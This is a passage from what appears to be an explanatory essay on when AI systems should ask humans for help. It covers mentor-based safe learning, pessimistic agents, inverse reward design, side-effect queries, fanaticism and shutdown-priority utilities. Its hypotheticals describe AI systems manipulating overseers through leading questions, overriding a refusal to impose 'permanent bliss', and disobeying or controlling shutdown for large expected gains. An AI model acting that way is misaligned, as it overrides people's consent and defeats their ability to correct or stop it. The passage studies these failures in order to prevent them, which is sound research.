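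The AI can learn from the mentor's answers only if they carry over to similar situations. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the AI takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $L$ is a constant. So if the AI borrows the mentor's action from a nearby situation, it adds little risk.

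The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted her action wrongly. The rest of the time, it draws a policy from the list, with heavier ones more likely, and finds the action that the policy recommends. It then looks in its records for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took *that same action*. If that situation differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, it asks her what to do, and otherwise it takes the recommended action.

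The AI can therefore ask about a situation that looks completely ordinary. Suppose an AI doctor sees a patient who closely resembles fifty earlier ones, all of whom the mentor sent home. If the policy the AI has sampled recommends surgery, the AI asks, because even the most similar patient on whom the mentor operated is very different from this one.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the AI makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can cost. With one dimension and a million decisions, the bounds come to about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, or 1 percent in total. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they only indicate the scale.) In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that over $T$ decisions, the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's by at most

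$$O\!\left(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T\right),$$

where $d$ measures how complicated the mentor's policy could be and $\sigma$ how evenly spread the situations are. The shortfall goes to zero as $T$ grows, and so does the proportion of decisions on which the AI asks.

This guarantee is much stronger than most in learning theory, which ensure only that the *average* loss per decision goes to zero. That is enough when a learner can recover from its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead bound the *total* chance of catastrophe. The table shows the difference for two hypothetical AI systems whose risk at each decision depends on the length of the run.

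| Decisions in the run ($T$) | First AI's risk per decision, $1/\sqrt{T}$ | First AI's total risk | Second AI's risk per decision, $1/T^{1.5}$ | Second AI's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 99.997% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | practically 100% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | practically 100% | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

The first AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its average risk goes to zero. Only the second AI has the kind of guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove.

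They also prove that no algorithm can do this without some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, and in each one a coin toss determined which of two actions is safe. An AI that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 of them and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. But over a million decisions the AI makes at least 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The theorem shows that in the worst case an AI must either keep asking at a steady rate or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

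Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a set that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were fatal. They conclude that an AI can also learn such sets when mistakes are fatal, provided it can ask the mentor for help.

### Heaven or hell

In that model, the AI only has to avoid catastrophe, and its shortfall is measured by comparing its actions with the mentor's on the same sequence of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an AI that must also earn reward, in a world where its actions determine which situations it meets next and some changes are permanent.

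The 2025 paper describes the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An AI has two actions, one leading to high reward forever (heaven) and the other to low reward forever (hell), and it can't tell which is which. It may end up in hell if it tries one, and it may miss heaven if it tries neither. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by judging the AI only on how well it does from its current situation. By that standard an AI in hell is doing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would make any difference. The 2025 paper instead starts the AI and the mentor from the same place, lets each act separately, and measures the gap between their total rewards.

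The AI uses the same method as before, except that it can now follow any learning algorithm that works well when mistakes are harmless, as long as it asks whenever the distance check fails. Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Since the AI never observes risk, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption at once. This keeps the AI about as likely as the mentor to end up in any given kind of situation, so it earns similar rewards.

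The guarantee for reward is weaker than the one for catastrophe. The average shortfall per step goes to zero, but the total can keep growing. Because the AI learns only what the mentor would do, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that the AI will ever outperform her.

An AI that asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar also never finishes learning in the sense that worried Yudkowsky. It asks less often as it gains experience, but the distance check still makes it ask if it meets something new after a million familiar decisions.

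### Planning for the worst plausible world

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter propose an AI that pursues reward but plans as though the world might be one of the worse ones it considers plausible. Their agent, as Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define it, ranks its models of the world by probability. It takes models from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$, and then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them:

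$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected reward of plan $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

The file assistant could have three models of what happens if it deletes the folder. The first has a probability of 90 percent, and in it deleting is worth 0.8. The second has a probability of 8 percent, and in it deleting is worth 0.5. In the third, at 2 percent, the folder is linked to a shared drive, so deleting it destroys everyone's work and is worth 0. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.4 in all three. The average value of deleting is 0.76, so an ordinary agent deletes the folder. So does a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$, because the first two models already cover 98 percent of the probability and the worst value they give is 0.5. But if $\beta$ is 0.99, the pessimistic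 agent also has to include the third model, so it leaves the folder alone.

Such an agent would learn little on its own because it avoids anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor and a rule for when to let her choose the action. The agent randomly draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. It defers to her if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's is 0.4, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 20 percent of the time. It also defers whenever all its available plans have a worst-case value of zero.

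Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ within a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's prior probability for the true model of the world. The proof uses a twin of that model, identical except that if $E$ ever happens, all reward stops forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of the twin divided by that of the true model. Since $E$ has never happened, no observation has made the twin less likely relative to the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent plans for, so any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

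The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that it asks her goes to zero.

The drawback is that $\beta$ has to be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the twin is 1,000 times less probable than that, a 99 percent guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first. If this raised the probability of the true model to one half, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough. But the theorem also covers good events, so an agent this pessimistic may be as reluctant to cure a disease for the first time as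 to cause a new one. Everything an agent does is also new in some detail, so it can act on its own only if $\beta$ is low enough to exclude some of the twins. If its prior favours simple models, the excluded twins will tend to be those for events that need long descriptions, which could include a complicated catastrophe.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, has the AI ask about *traps*, states in which it has permanently lost the chance of a good long-term result. She notes that algorithms which explore at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter. Her AI has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis and starts to follow the best plan under it. It takes each action in the plan only if the advisor might take that action under *every* hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise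 it lets the advisor act and watches.

Asking works here because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never walks into a trap. Whenever the advisor takes an action, the AI learns that the action is safe in that state. The advisor needs only some minimum chance of taking the best action each time, so it doesn't have to be good at the task. The AI can therefore do much better than its advisor, and with a long enough planning horizon it does nearly as well as possible.

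Unlike the simple KWIK learner with its three hypotheses, Kosoy's AI drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It may then take an action that would be a trap under the dropped hypothesis. The threshold gets lower as the planning horizon gets longer, but it is above zero for any actual AI. A small enough chance of disaster therefore doesn't make the AI ask.

### When the instructions leave something out

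A situation may also be unfamiliar because the AI's designers never considered it when they wrote the AI's objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) addresses this by having the AI treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designers want in the settings they had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of what they want.

In one example, Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly on a grid called Lavaland while staying off the grass. Her reward function works well on test maps of dirt and grass, but she doesn't think of lava, and Rob's next map contains some. Suppose Rob loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes 4 steps, two of them across lava, and the way round takes 10. If Alice's function has no penalty for lava and Rob takes it literally, he crosses the lava. With inverse reward design, he instead considers which reward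 functions would have led Alice to write the one she did. Because her test maps had no lava, functions that deduct 100 points for each square of lava fit as well as functions that deduct nothing. Rob plans cautiously, so he goes round.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously. Rob can maximise the worst-case reward of each square he enters or of his whole route, or he can compare rewards with those of a reference point. Taking the worst case for each square is more cautious than taking it for the whole route, because a different reward function can be the worst one at each square.

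Rob avoided the lava even when Alice hadn't labeled it for him and he had to work from raw observations. This partly answers the worry about the sister's thesis, since the designer didn't have to list the danger. But Lavaland is a tiny world, and Rob would have been just as wary of a harmless new surface such as carpet. He also doesn't ask Alice about lava, so if the only way to the target crossed something new, he would have to take the risk or give up.

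A robot that can ask has a third choice. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh design a robot that may change only features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, several doors and some boxes. By default it uses the best plan that has no side effects, and it can ask the user one question about which side effects they would allow.

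The robot chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose compared with knowing everything the user would permit. Suppose the route over the carpet is worth 10 points, a route through a closed door 8, a route that involves moving a box 6, and the long way round, which disturbs nothing, 2. In this simplified version, the robot can ask about one of the three side effects.

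| The robot asks about | Worst case | Points it gets | Points it could have had | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the carpet | she forbids the carpet but would allow the door | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| the door | she forbids the door but would allow the carpet | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| the box | she forbids moving the box but would allow the carpet | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet without needing to know how likely she is to say yes. This helps if its guesses about people are poor but can waste a question if they are good. If there is a 5 percent chance that she will allow the carpet and a 90 percent chance that she will allow the door, asking about the carpet gains 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points on average, while asking about the door gains 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. But a poor choice of question only makes the robot less useful, not less safe, because it stays off the carpet unless she has said yes.

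In a shorter version of the work, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang and colleagues report that their method chooses a question much faster than a more exhaustive search does, and that its questions are better than those chosen by the best known shortcut. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the robot has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot then asks about as few side effects as it can until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If the carpet covered every route to the switch and the user wouldn't let the robot cross it, the robot should report that it couldn't do the job.

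### Similarity, safe mentors and the number of questions

These proposals are practical only if the AI can recognise what is unfamiliar, the person it learns from is reliable enough, and the AI doesn't ask too often.

| Proposal | What counts as unfamiliar | What the person must be like | How much the AI asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | plausible hypotheses disagree | gives the right answer | a limited number of times, if the hypotheses are simple |
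| Plaut and colleagues | no similar case where the mentor took the same action | almost always acts safely | less and less, but very slowly if situations have many dimensions |
| Cohen and Hutter | a plausible model predicts disaster | would not cause the disaster herself | with a probability that falls to zero at an unknown rate |
| Kosoy | under some remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the action | never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | a limited number of times, in finite problems |
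| Inverse reward design | plausible reward functions disagree | wrote a reward function that works in testing | never |
| Zhang and colleagues | a side effect without permission | knows which side effects she minds | once, or as little as possible |

Plaut and colleagues admit that their AI needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. They give an example from X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry much the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an AI that compared spots only by size would treat two very different cases as alike, and it wouldn't ask. They reply that a better measure would place such cases far apart. The AI would only have to tell how far a new case is from past ones, without knowing how the measure works. Somebody still has to supply that measure, and it would have to place a folder containing a thesis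 far from an otherwise identical folder without one.

KWIK learning and Kosoy's method need no measure of distance, but they need their list of hypotheses to include the true one. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption nearly harmless by including every model of the world that a computer could simulate. They acknowledge that nobody could run the resulting agent, but they hope practical approximations will keep some of its safety. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a complete list of features, because a robot whose list includes carpets and boxes but not noise can wake the baby without asking.

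All three mentor theorems depend heavily on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues show only that the AI will be nearly as safe as its mentor, and they suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a job if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. Kosoy's advisor can be mediocre but must never enter a trap. These conditions are demanding for real people, who make mistakes. But the mentor has an easier job than Alice had in judging her assistant's proposals, because the mentor chooses the action herself. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even if she would never have come up with it herself.

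Plaut et al. and Kosoy also assume that the AI can't change how its mentor behaves, which rules out the manipulation Armstrong describes. In all three models, the mentor acts only when the AI calls on her, so none of them replaces an off switch.

The number of questions may be the biggest practical obstacle. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 bound on the proportion of decisions that need a question shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows what this means for situations with different numbers of dimensions.

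| Dimensions | Share of the first million decisions that may need a question | Decisions before the share falls to one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

A description of a hospital patient could easily have 100 dimensions. The upper bounds are for the worst case, so an AI that meets mostly similar patients might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect the bounds could improve a lot if the AI began with records of past decisions instead of learning everything by asking.

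Kosoy's bound avoids the problem of dimensions because it covers only a finite number of states, but its numbers are no more practical. If there are 10 hypotheses and 10 actions, the advisor takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, and the constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is 1, then the AI must plan over more than 4 quadrillion steps before the bound guarantees a result within 1 percent of the best possible. Cohen and Hutter give no figures for how soon their agent stops asking, and they know of no such bounds for environments as general as theirs. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks few questions because it has a short list of side effects and a user who can decide whether each one is acceptable.

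## How likely must a drastic wish be before the AI asks about it?

In a discussion of Armstrong's posts on reward learning, a commenter suggested that an AI should ask its overseer the questions with the highest value of information. Armstrong thought this could be extremely manipulative. Some series of questions might lead the AI to conclude that people want it to lobotomise them, drug them into permanent bliss and never change them again. The AI would have a reason to look for those questions, because that conclusion would let it score very highly.

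The commenter replied that this depends on how likely the AI already thinks it is that people want permanent bliss. If it thinks this is very unlikely, the question is hardly worth asking, and the AI leaves people alone. If it is seriously unsure, it should ask before it does anything, and the commenter saw little harm in the question. But if the AI is nearly certain that people want permanent bliss, the commenter wrote, "we have lost". The commenter concluded that designers mainly need to prevent an AI from becoming confident and badly wrong, which they considered a statistical problem.

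The commenter also argued that an AI gains nothing from leading questions if it can't expect them to raise an outcome's score on average. Armstrong answered that this is his condition of unriggability, and that an AI that meets it can still choose a convenient person to ask. In *Reward function learning*, a household robot meets the condition, but because the adult is a step further away, it lets an infant who answers at random choose its task.

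They also disagreed about the new preferences a person forms when an AI asks her a question. Armstrong thought nobody could cleanly separate the forming of new preferences from what she and the AI learn about her existing ones. The commenter replied that the AI doesn't need to predict the new preferences, since it can act on its best current guess and accept whatever changes people make later. This is a poor safeguard against lobotomising people into permanent bliss, because they won't ask for changes afterwards.

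### The range in which an AI asks

The commenter's three cases leave open how low a "very low" probability is and how certain "nearly certain" is. Let $p$ be the probability that people want the drastic act, $g$ the gain if they do, $L$ the loss if they don't, and $c$ the cost of asking. Suppose that people always answer correctly. The AI's options are then worth:

- $pg - (1-p)L$ if it acts without asking,
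- $0$ if it leaves people alone,
- $pg - c$ if it asks and does what they say.

Asking beats acting when $(1-p)L$ is greater than $c$, and it beats leaving people alone when $pg$ is greater than $c$. The AI therefore asks when

$$\frac{c}{g} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If $g$ and $L$ are both 1,000,000 and $c$ is 1, the AI asks whenever $p$ is between 0.000001 and 0.999999. So an AI with any serious doubt will ask, which supports the commenter's second case.

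Above a probability of 0.999999, the AI acts without asking. If its probabilities are accurate, it loses less on average than the 1 point it would lose by asking. But if it is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, it loses an average of 1,000 points per case to avoid losing 1. The table shows how the same error rate affects acts with different stakes, again assuming that asking loses 1 point.

| Loss if people don't want the act | Confidence above which the AI stops asking | Average loss if it is really wrong once in 1,000 cases |
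|---|---|---|
| 90 (the project folder) | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 99.9999999% | 1 million |

If an AI is wrong at least once in 1,000 cases even when it is most confident, it should ask before any act that could do more than 1,000 times as much harm as asking would. This holds whatever probability it calculates for the particular case. The same error rate doesn't justify a question when only a folder is at stake.

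To follow this rule, the AI or its designers would have to know the AI's error rate, which is hard to measure for drastic acts. Testers who want to be 95 percent sure that an AI errs less than once in a million cases need about 3 million independent cases without an error. Few drastic acts come up that often, and letting an AI perform 3 million of them as a test would be unacceptable.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that an AI with no uncertainty never defers to a person if messages carry a penalty, even if the person never makes mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations, with no penalty for messages, in which a robot saw 30 noisy choices by a person and had to decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. The robot never deferred if it reduced what it had learned to a single best estimate,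 as an ordinary neural network does.

They advise anyone who wants to keep supervising an AI not to penalise it for sending messages. If the designer sets this penalty, $c$, to zero, an AI with perfectly reliable overseers has a reason to ask whenever it is not certain what they want. It will also ask about trivial matters, because its objective no longer includes the time people spend answering.

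### When one yes is not enough

The commenter's second case assumes that people answer correctly. Suppose $p$ is 0.001, and people who don't want permanent bliss say yes by mistake 1 percent of the time, perhaps because they misread the question. Among 100,000 people, 100 want it, and all of them say yes. Of the 99,900 who don't want it, 999 also say yes. A yes therefore raises the probability that someone wants it to only 100/1,099, or about 9 percent.

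With $g$ and $L$ at 1,000,000, an AI that treats one yes as decisive does harm by asking. On average, it gains 1,000 points from the people who really want bliss, but loses 9,990 from those who say yes by mistake and 1 from asking, for an expected result of −8,991. If it couldn't ask, it would leave people alone, and the result would be 0. When $g$ and $L$ are equal, treating one yes as decisive does harm whenever mistaken approvals are more common than real ones.

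Alice's assistant avoided this problem because she wanted most of the hotels it found. But a drastic act may be something almost nobody wants, in which case most approvals of it will be mistakes, even when they come from a careful person.

An AI that updates correctly would not act on a probability of 9 percent, but it could ask again. If mistakes are independent, each further yes multiplies the odds by 100.

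| Number of times she has said yes | Probability that she wants it | Expected loss from acting on a mistaken yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 909,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 91,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 998 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 10 |
| 5 | 99.99999% | 0.1 |

After four yeses, asking another question is still worth losing 1 point, but after the fifth it isn't, so the AI acts. The AI expects the whole plan to score about 999 points, because the plan almost always ends with a no to the first question.

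But the mistakes may not be independent. Someone who misunderstands the word "bliss" will probably misunderstand it all five times she is asked. If she repeats the same mistake every time, the later answers add no information, and the right probability is still 9 percent. An AI that assumed independent mistakes would be more than 99.9999 percent sure, and would drug her without asking again.

### An improbable wish with enormous stakes

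The commenter thought people were safe if the AI gave a very low probability to their wanting bliss. This is true only if the AI doesn't also think that bliss would be enormously good for people who wanted it. Suppose that $p$ is 0.0001, $g$ is 100 billion and $L$ is 1,000,000. Acting without asking is then worth

$$0.0001 \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000 - 0.9999 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 9{,}000{,}100.$$

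An AI that can't ask therefore drugs people into permanent bliss, even though it is 99.99 percent sure that they don't want it. It would do so if the probability that they want it were anything above about 1 in 100,000.

If the AI can ask and expects a reliable answer, asking is worth almost 10 million, so it asks and accepts a no. But if it thinks that more than about 10 percent of the people who would want bliss will refuse it when asked, it will go ahead even after a refusal. An AI could plausibly come to believe this, since Armstrong's heroin example involves people who avoid a drug until they have taken it.

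MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a similar problem called *fanaticism*. They ask how someone should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. One answer is to calculate each option's expected value by averaging its value under each theory, weighted by the theory's probability. A theory under which the stakes are huge can then dominate the decision even if it is very improbable.

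In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism, under which the lie is worth 9.99 points. He gives the other 1 percent to an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If absolutism makes a lie infinitely bad, the expected value of lying is minus infinity. It would still be minus infinity if Doug thought absolutism had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

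The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that Doug could either accept the conclusion or give such theories a probability of zero or infinitely close to it. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. If Doug gives absolutism a probability of zero, no evidence could ever change his mind, even the voice of God telling him that absolutism is true. And if he accepts infinite stakes, he should also give some probability to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options may then be infinitely bad, and expected value no longer helps him choose. An AI would face the same problem if it thought that permanent bliss might be infinitely good but might also be infinitely bad.

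Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must accept gambles on tiny probabilities when the stakes are huge but finite. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 argument by Wilkinson that a coherent system of values requires accepting them, and a 2025 rebuttal by Bottomley and Williamson. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem arises with uncertainty about facts as much as with uncertainty about morality, and that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

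### Comparing points across hypotheses

It is also unclear what a point means in the figure of 100 billion. Doubling every number in a utility function, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the preferences it describes. Under the hypothesis that a person wants bliss, the AI can meaningfully say that bliss would be a million times as great an improvement for her as a good dinner, and it can use this to predict which gambles she would take. But it can't work out from this how a gain under that hypothesis compares with a loss under the rival hypothesis that she dreads bliss.

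Suppose the designer divides every number under the first hypothesis by 100,000. The gain $g$ falls from 100 billion to 1,000,000, and acting without asking is worth 100 − 999,900 = −999,800. The AI now leaves people alone, although each hypothesis still implies the same choices as before. Asking a person more questions about her choices won't settle which scale is right, because someone who wants bliss would give the same answers on both.

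MacAskill and colleagues use this to make Doug's problem less severe. If saving a life matters equally under both theories, the lie is infinitely bad under absolutism. But we could instead assume that a lie is equally bad under both. Under absolutism, saving lives would then only break ties between options with the same number of lies, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more natural, but they aren't certain. They calculate that if Doug gives the second comparison even about a hundredth of the probability he gives absolutism, he should tell the lie.

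When two theories have no common measure at all, one recommendation is to rescale them so that their values have the same variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. If the AI's only options are to drug people or leave them alone, this makes $g$ and $L$ equal, and an AI that can't ask will drug them only if $p$ is above one half.

The result is less reassuring if the designer counts more options. Suppose there are a million possible actions. Under the first hypothesis, bliss is the only one worth anything. Under the second, half the actions are worth 1, and the other half, including bliss, are worth −1. If the two hypotheses are scaled to have equal variances, choosing bliss would gain about 1,000 points if the first is true and lose 2 points, compared with a good action, if the second is true. The AI would then act on the first hypothesis whenever its probability was above about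 0.2 percent. A hypothesis that concentrates all value in one exotic outcome therefore still gets extra weight, and the amount depends on how many other actions the designer counts.

Another suggestion is to use only the order in which a theory ranks the options, which removes the huge numbers. MacAskill and colleagues consider this for absolutism. If an AI treated every hypothesis this way, it would ignore small chances of enormous gains or losses. With two options, it would accept a 1 percent chance of killing someone for a 99 percent chance of saving her a little time.

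### Capping the stakes

The standard response to fanaticism is to put upper and lower limits on utility. If every outcome must be worth between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 points, fulfilling an improbable wish can't be worth 100 billion. At $p$ = 0.0001, the possible gain from bliss adds at most 100 points to the expected value of acting, so the AI leaves people alone.

MacAskill and colleagues think this has severe problems of its own, because choices depend on the past in odd ways and become bizarre close to a limit. Suppose a war has already brought the total down to −999,990. Another disaster can now lower it by only 10 points. If asking a question lowers the total by 1 point, the AI will act without asking once it is 90 percent sure that people approve. Before the war, it would have asked about the same act unless it was at least 99.9999 percent sure. The war therefore makes the AI much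 more willing to risk another disaster without consulting people.

A cap also doesn't settle how to compare hypotheses. Suppose the bliss hypothesis uses the whole range up to 1,000,000, while under its rival the worst thing that can happen to anyone is a loss of 1,000 points. An AI that can't ask will then act on the bliss hypothesis whenever its probability is above about 0.1 percent. Pessimistic agents like Cohen and Hutter's don't gamble on a small chance of a huge gain, but they are also reluctant to do good things for the first time.

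### Ranking permission above the task

An AI could also put permission first, as in Nayebi's scheme, where it maximises a weighted sum of five parts:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5.$$

$U_1$ is for deference. It is 1 if the AI waits for a person's decision and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. $U_2$, $U_3$ and $U_4$ are for keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact. $U_5$ measures success at the task and has to stay between two limits, $-B$ and $B$. One condition on the weights is

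$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

For example, suppose $B$ is 1 million and the five weights are, in order, 4.3 million, 2.3 million, 2.2 million, 2.1 million and 1. An AI that acts without waiting loses 8.6 million points for deference. Truthfulness, low impact and the task together can make up at most 8.5 million of that. The AI therefore waits for permission even if it is certain that people want the act.

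This removes the upper limit on when the AI asks, so the AI no longer skips the question when it is confidently wrong. The decision to wait also no longer depends on how the designer scales the hypotheses, but the scale still affects what the AI proposes. If an improbable wish for bliss dominates the task part of its objective, the AI may keep proposing bliss.

Nayebi proves that an AI can always defer to people and still do harm on average. He rules this out by assuming that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that she stops the AI whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping, given what she knows. The people who approve bliss by mistake 1 percent of the time don't meet this condition. An AI that proposed bliss to them and acted on a single yes would lose almost 9,000 points per proposal, even if it always waited for their answer.

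In Nayebi's single-round game, the AI also waits for approval of harmless actions, because $U_1$ doesn't depend on what is at stake. An assistant built this way would ask before deleting any temporary file. Its designer could reduce the questions by exempting minor actions, but would then have to specify which actions are minor. An AI with a wrong view of what people want might count permanent bliss as minor.

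### Infinite priority and incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues give an instruction to shut down infinitely more weight than the task. With ordinary utilities, enough small gains always outweigh a large loss, which mathematicians call the *Archimedean property*. If obeying a shutdown instruction were worth 1 billion points, an AI would disobey it for a 10 percent chance of gaining 100 billion. Benavoli and colleagues instead give each option more than one number and compare the options the way a dictionary orders words. They compare obedience to the instruction first, and success at the task only if the options tie on obedience.

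The AI should not have a general preference for being on or off, or it would try to control the shutdown button. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the AI assign a higher value to whichever option the person asks for, shutting down or carrying on. They admit that this simple idea is hard for an AI to learn from examples of people's preferences.

Giving obedience infinite priority can cause the same trouble as Doug's absolutism. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI has misheard an instruction, and that it can halve this chance by stopping its task to test the microphone. An AI that maximises the probability of obedience before it considers anything else will test the microphone, then look for a way to halve the remaining chance, and never return to the task.

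With finite weights like those in the example of Nayebi's scheme, the AI would return to the task but would also accept some risk of acting without permission. A 1 percent risk would lower its expected score by 86,000 points, which a good enough result at the task could offset. Neither problem arises in his single-round game, because $U_1$ depends only on the AI's own choice to wait. With either approach, designers would do better to prioritize something the AI can be sure of, such as whether it waited, over an outcome it can only make more or less likely.

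Benavoli and colleagues also question the assumption that a person can always say which of two outcomes she prefers. Suppose she cares about both pleasure and freedom, but has no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Permanent bliss would give her more pleasure but less freedom than her present life. If the AI forces her to choose, she may pick bliss today and her present life tomorrow. The AI will then conclude that she makes mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

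They propose that people should be able to say they can't compare the options, and that the AI should learn several utility functions for one person. It could treat one option as better only if that option scores higher on all of them. In this example, the AI would have no basis for choosing bliss, however many points bliss scored for pleasure.

The disadvantage is that the AI may be unable to compare much else. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99 percent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01 percent to a theory on which nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent somebody else's headache. If she favours an option only when every possible way of filling in the missing comparisons favours it, she can't conclude that she should save the lives. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the theories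 to equal variance, which again makes the result depend on a choice of scale.

### The one case nobody asks about

All these calculations start from a probability, which the AI may estimate from how well its past judgments matched people's answers. Cross and colleagues show how this can mislead the AI. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches while two trains approach a junction. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash. The AI has learned people's values correctly for three of the four combinations of switch settings.

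| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value according to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Answers to questions about the first three settings would confirm everything the AI believes. A dispatcher might never think to ask the AI what it thinks of a crash, and the AI has no reason to bring it up because it is sure. It chooses the setting with the highest value, which crashes the trains.

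The error becomes harder to find with more switches. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. If the AI misjudges one of them, it still agrees with people about more than 99.9999 percent of settings, and 1,000 questions about randomly chosen settings have about a 0.1 percent chance of including the bad one. An AI that used this rate of agreement as its probability of being right would be just confident enough to stop asking about a loss of 1,000,000. But the AI chooses the setting it scores highest, not a random one, so if it gives the crash the highest score, it will choose the crash every time.

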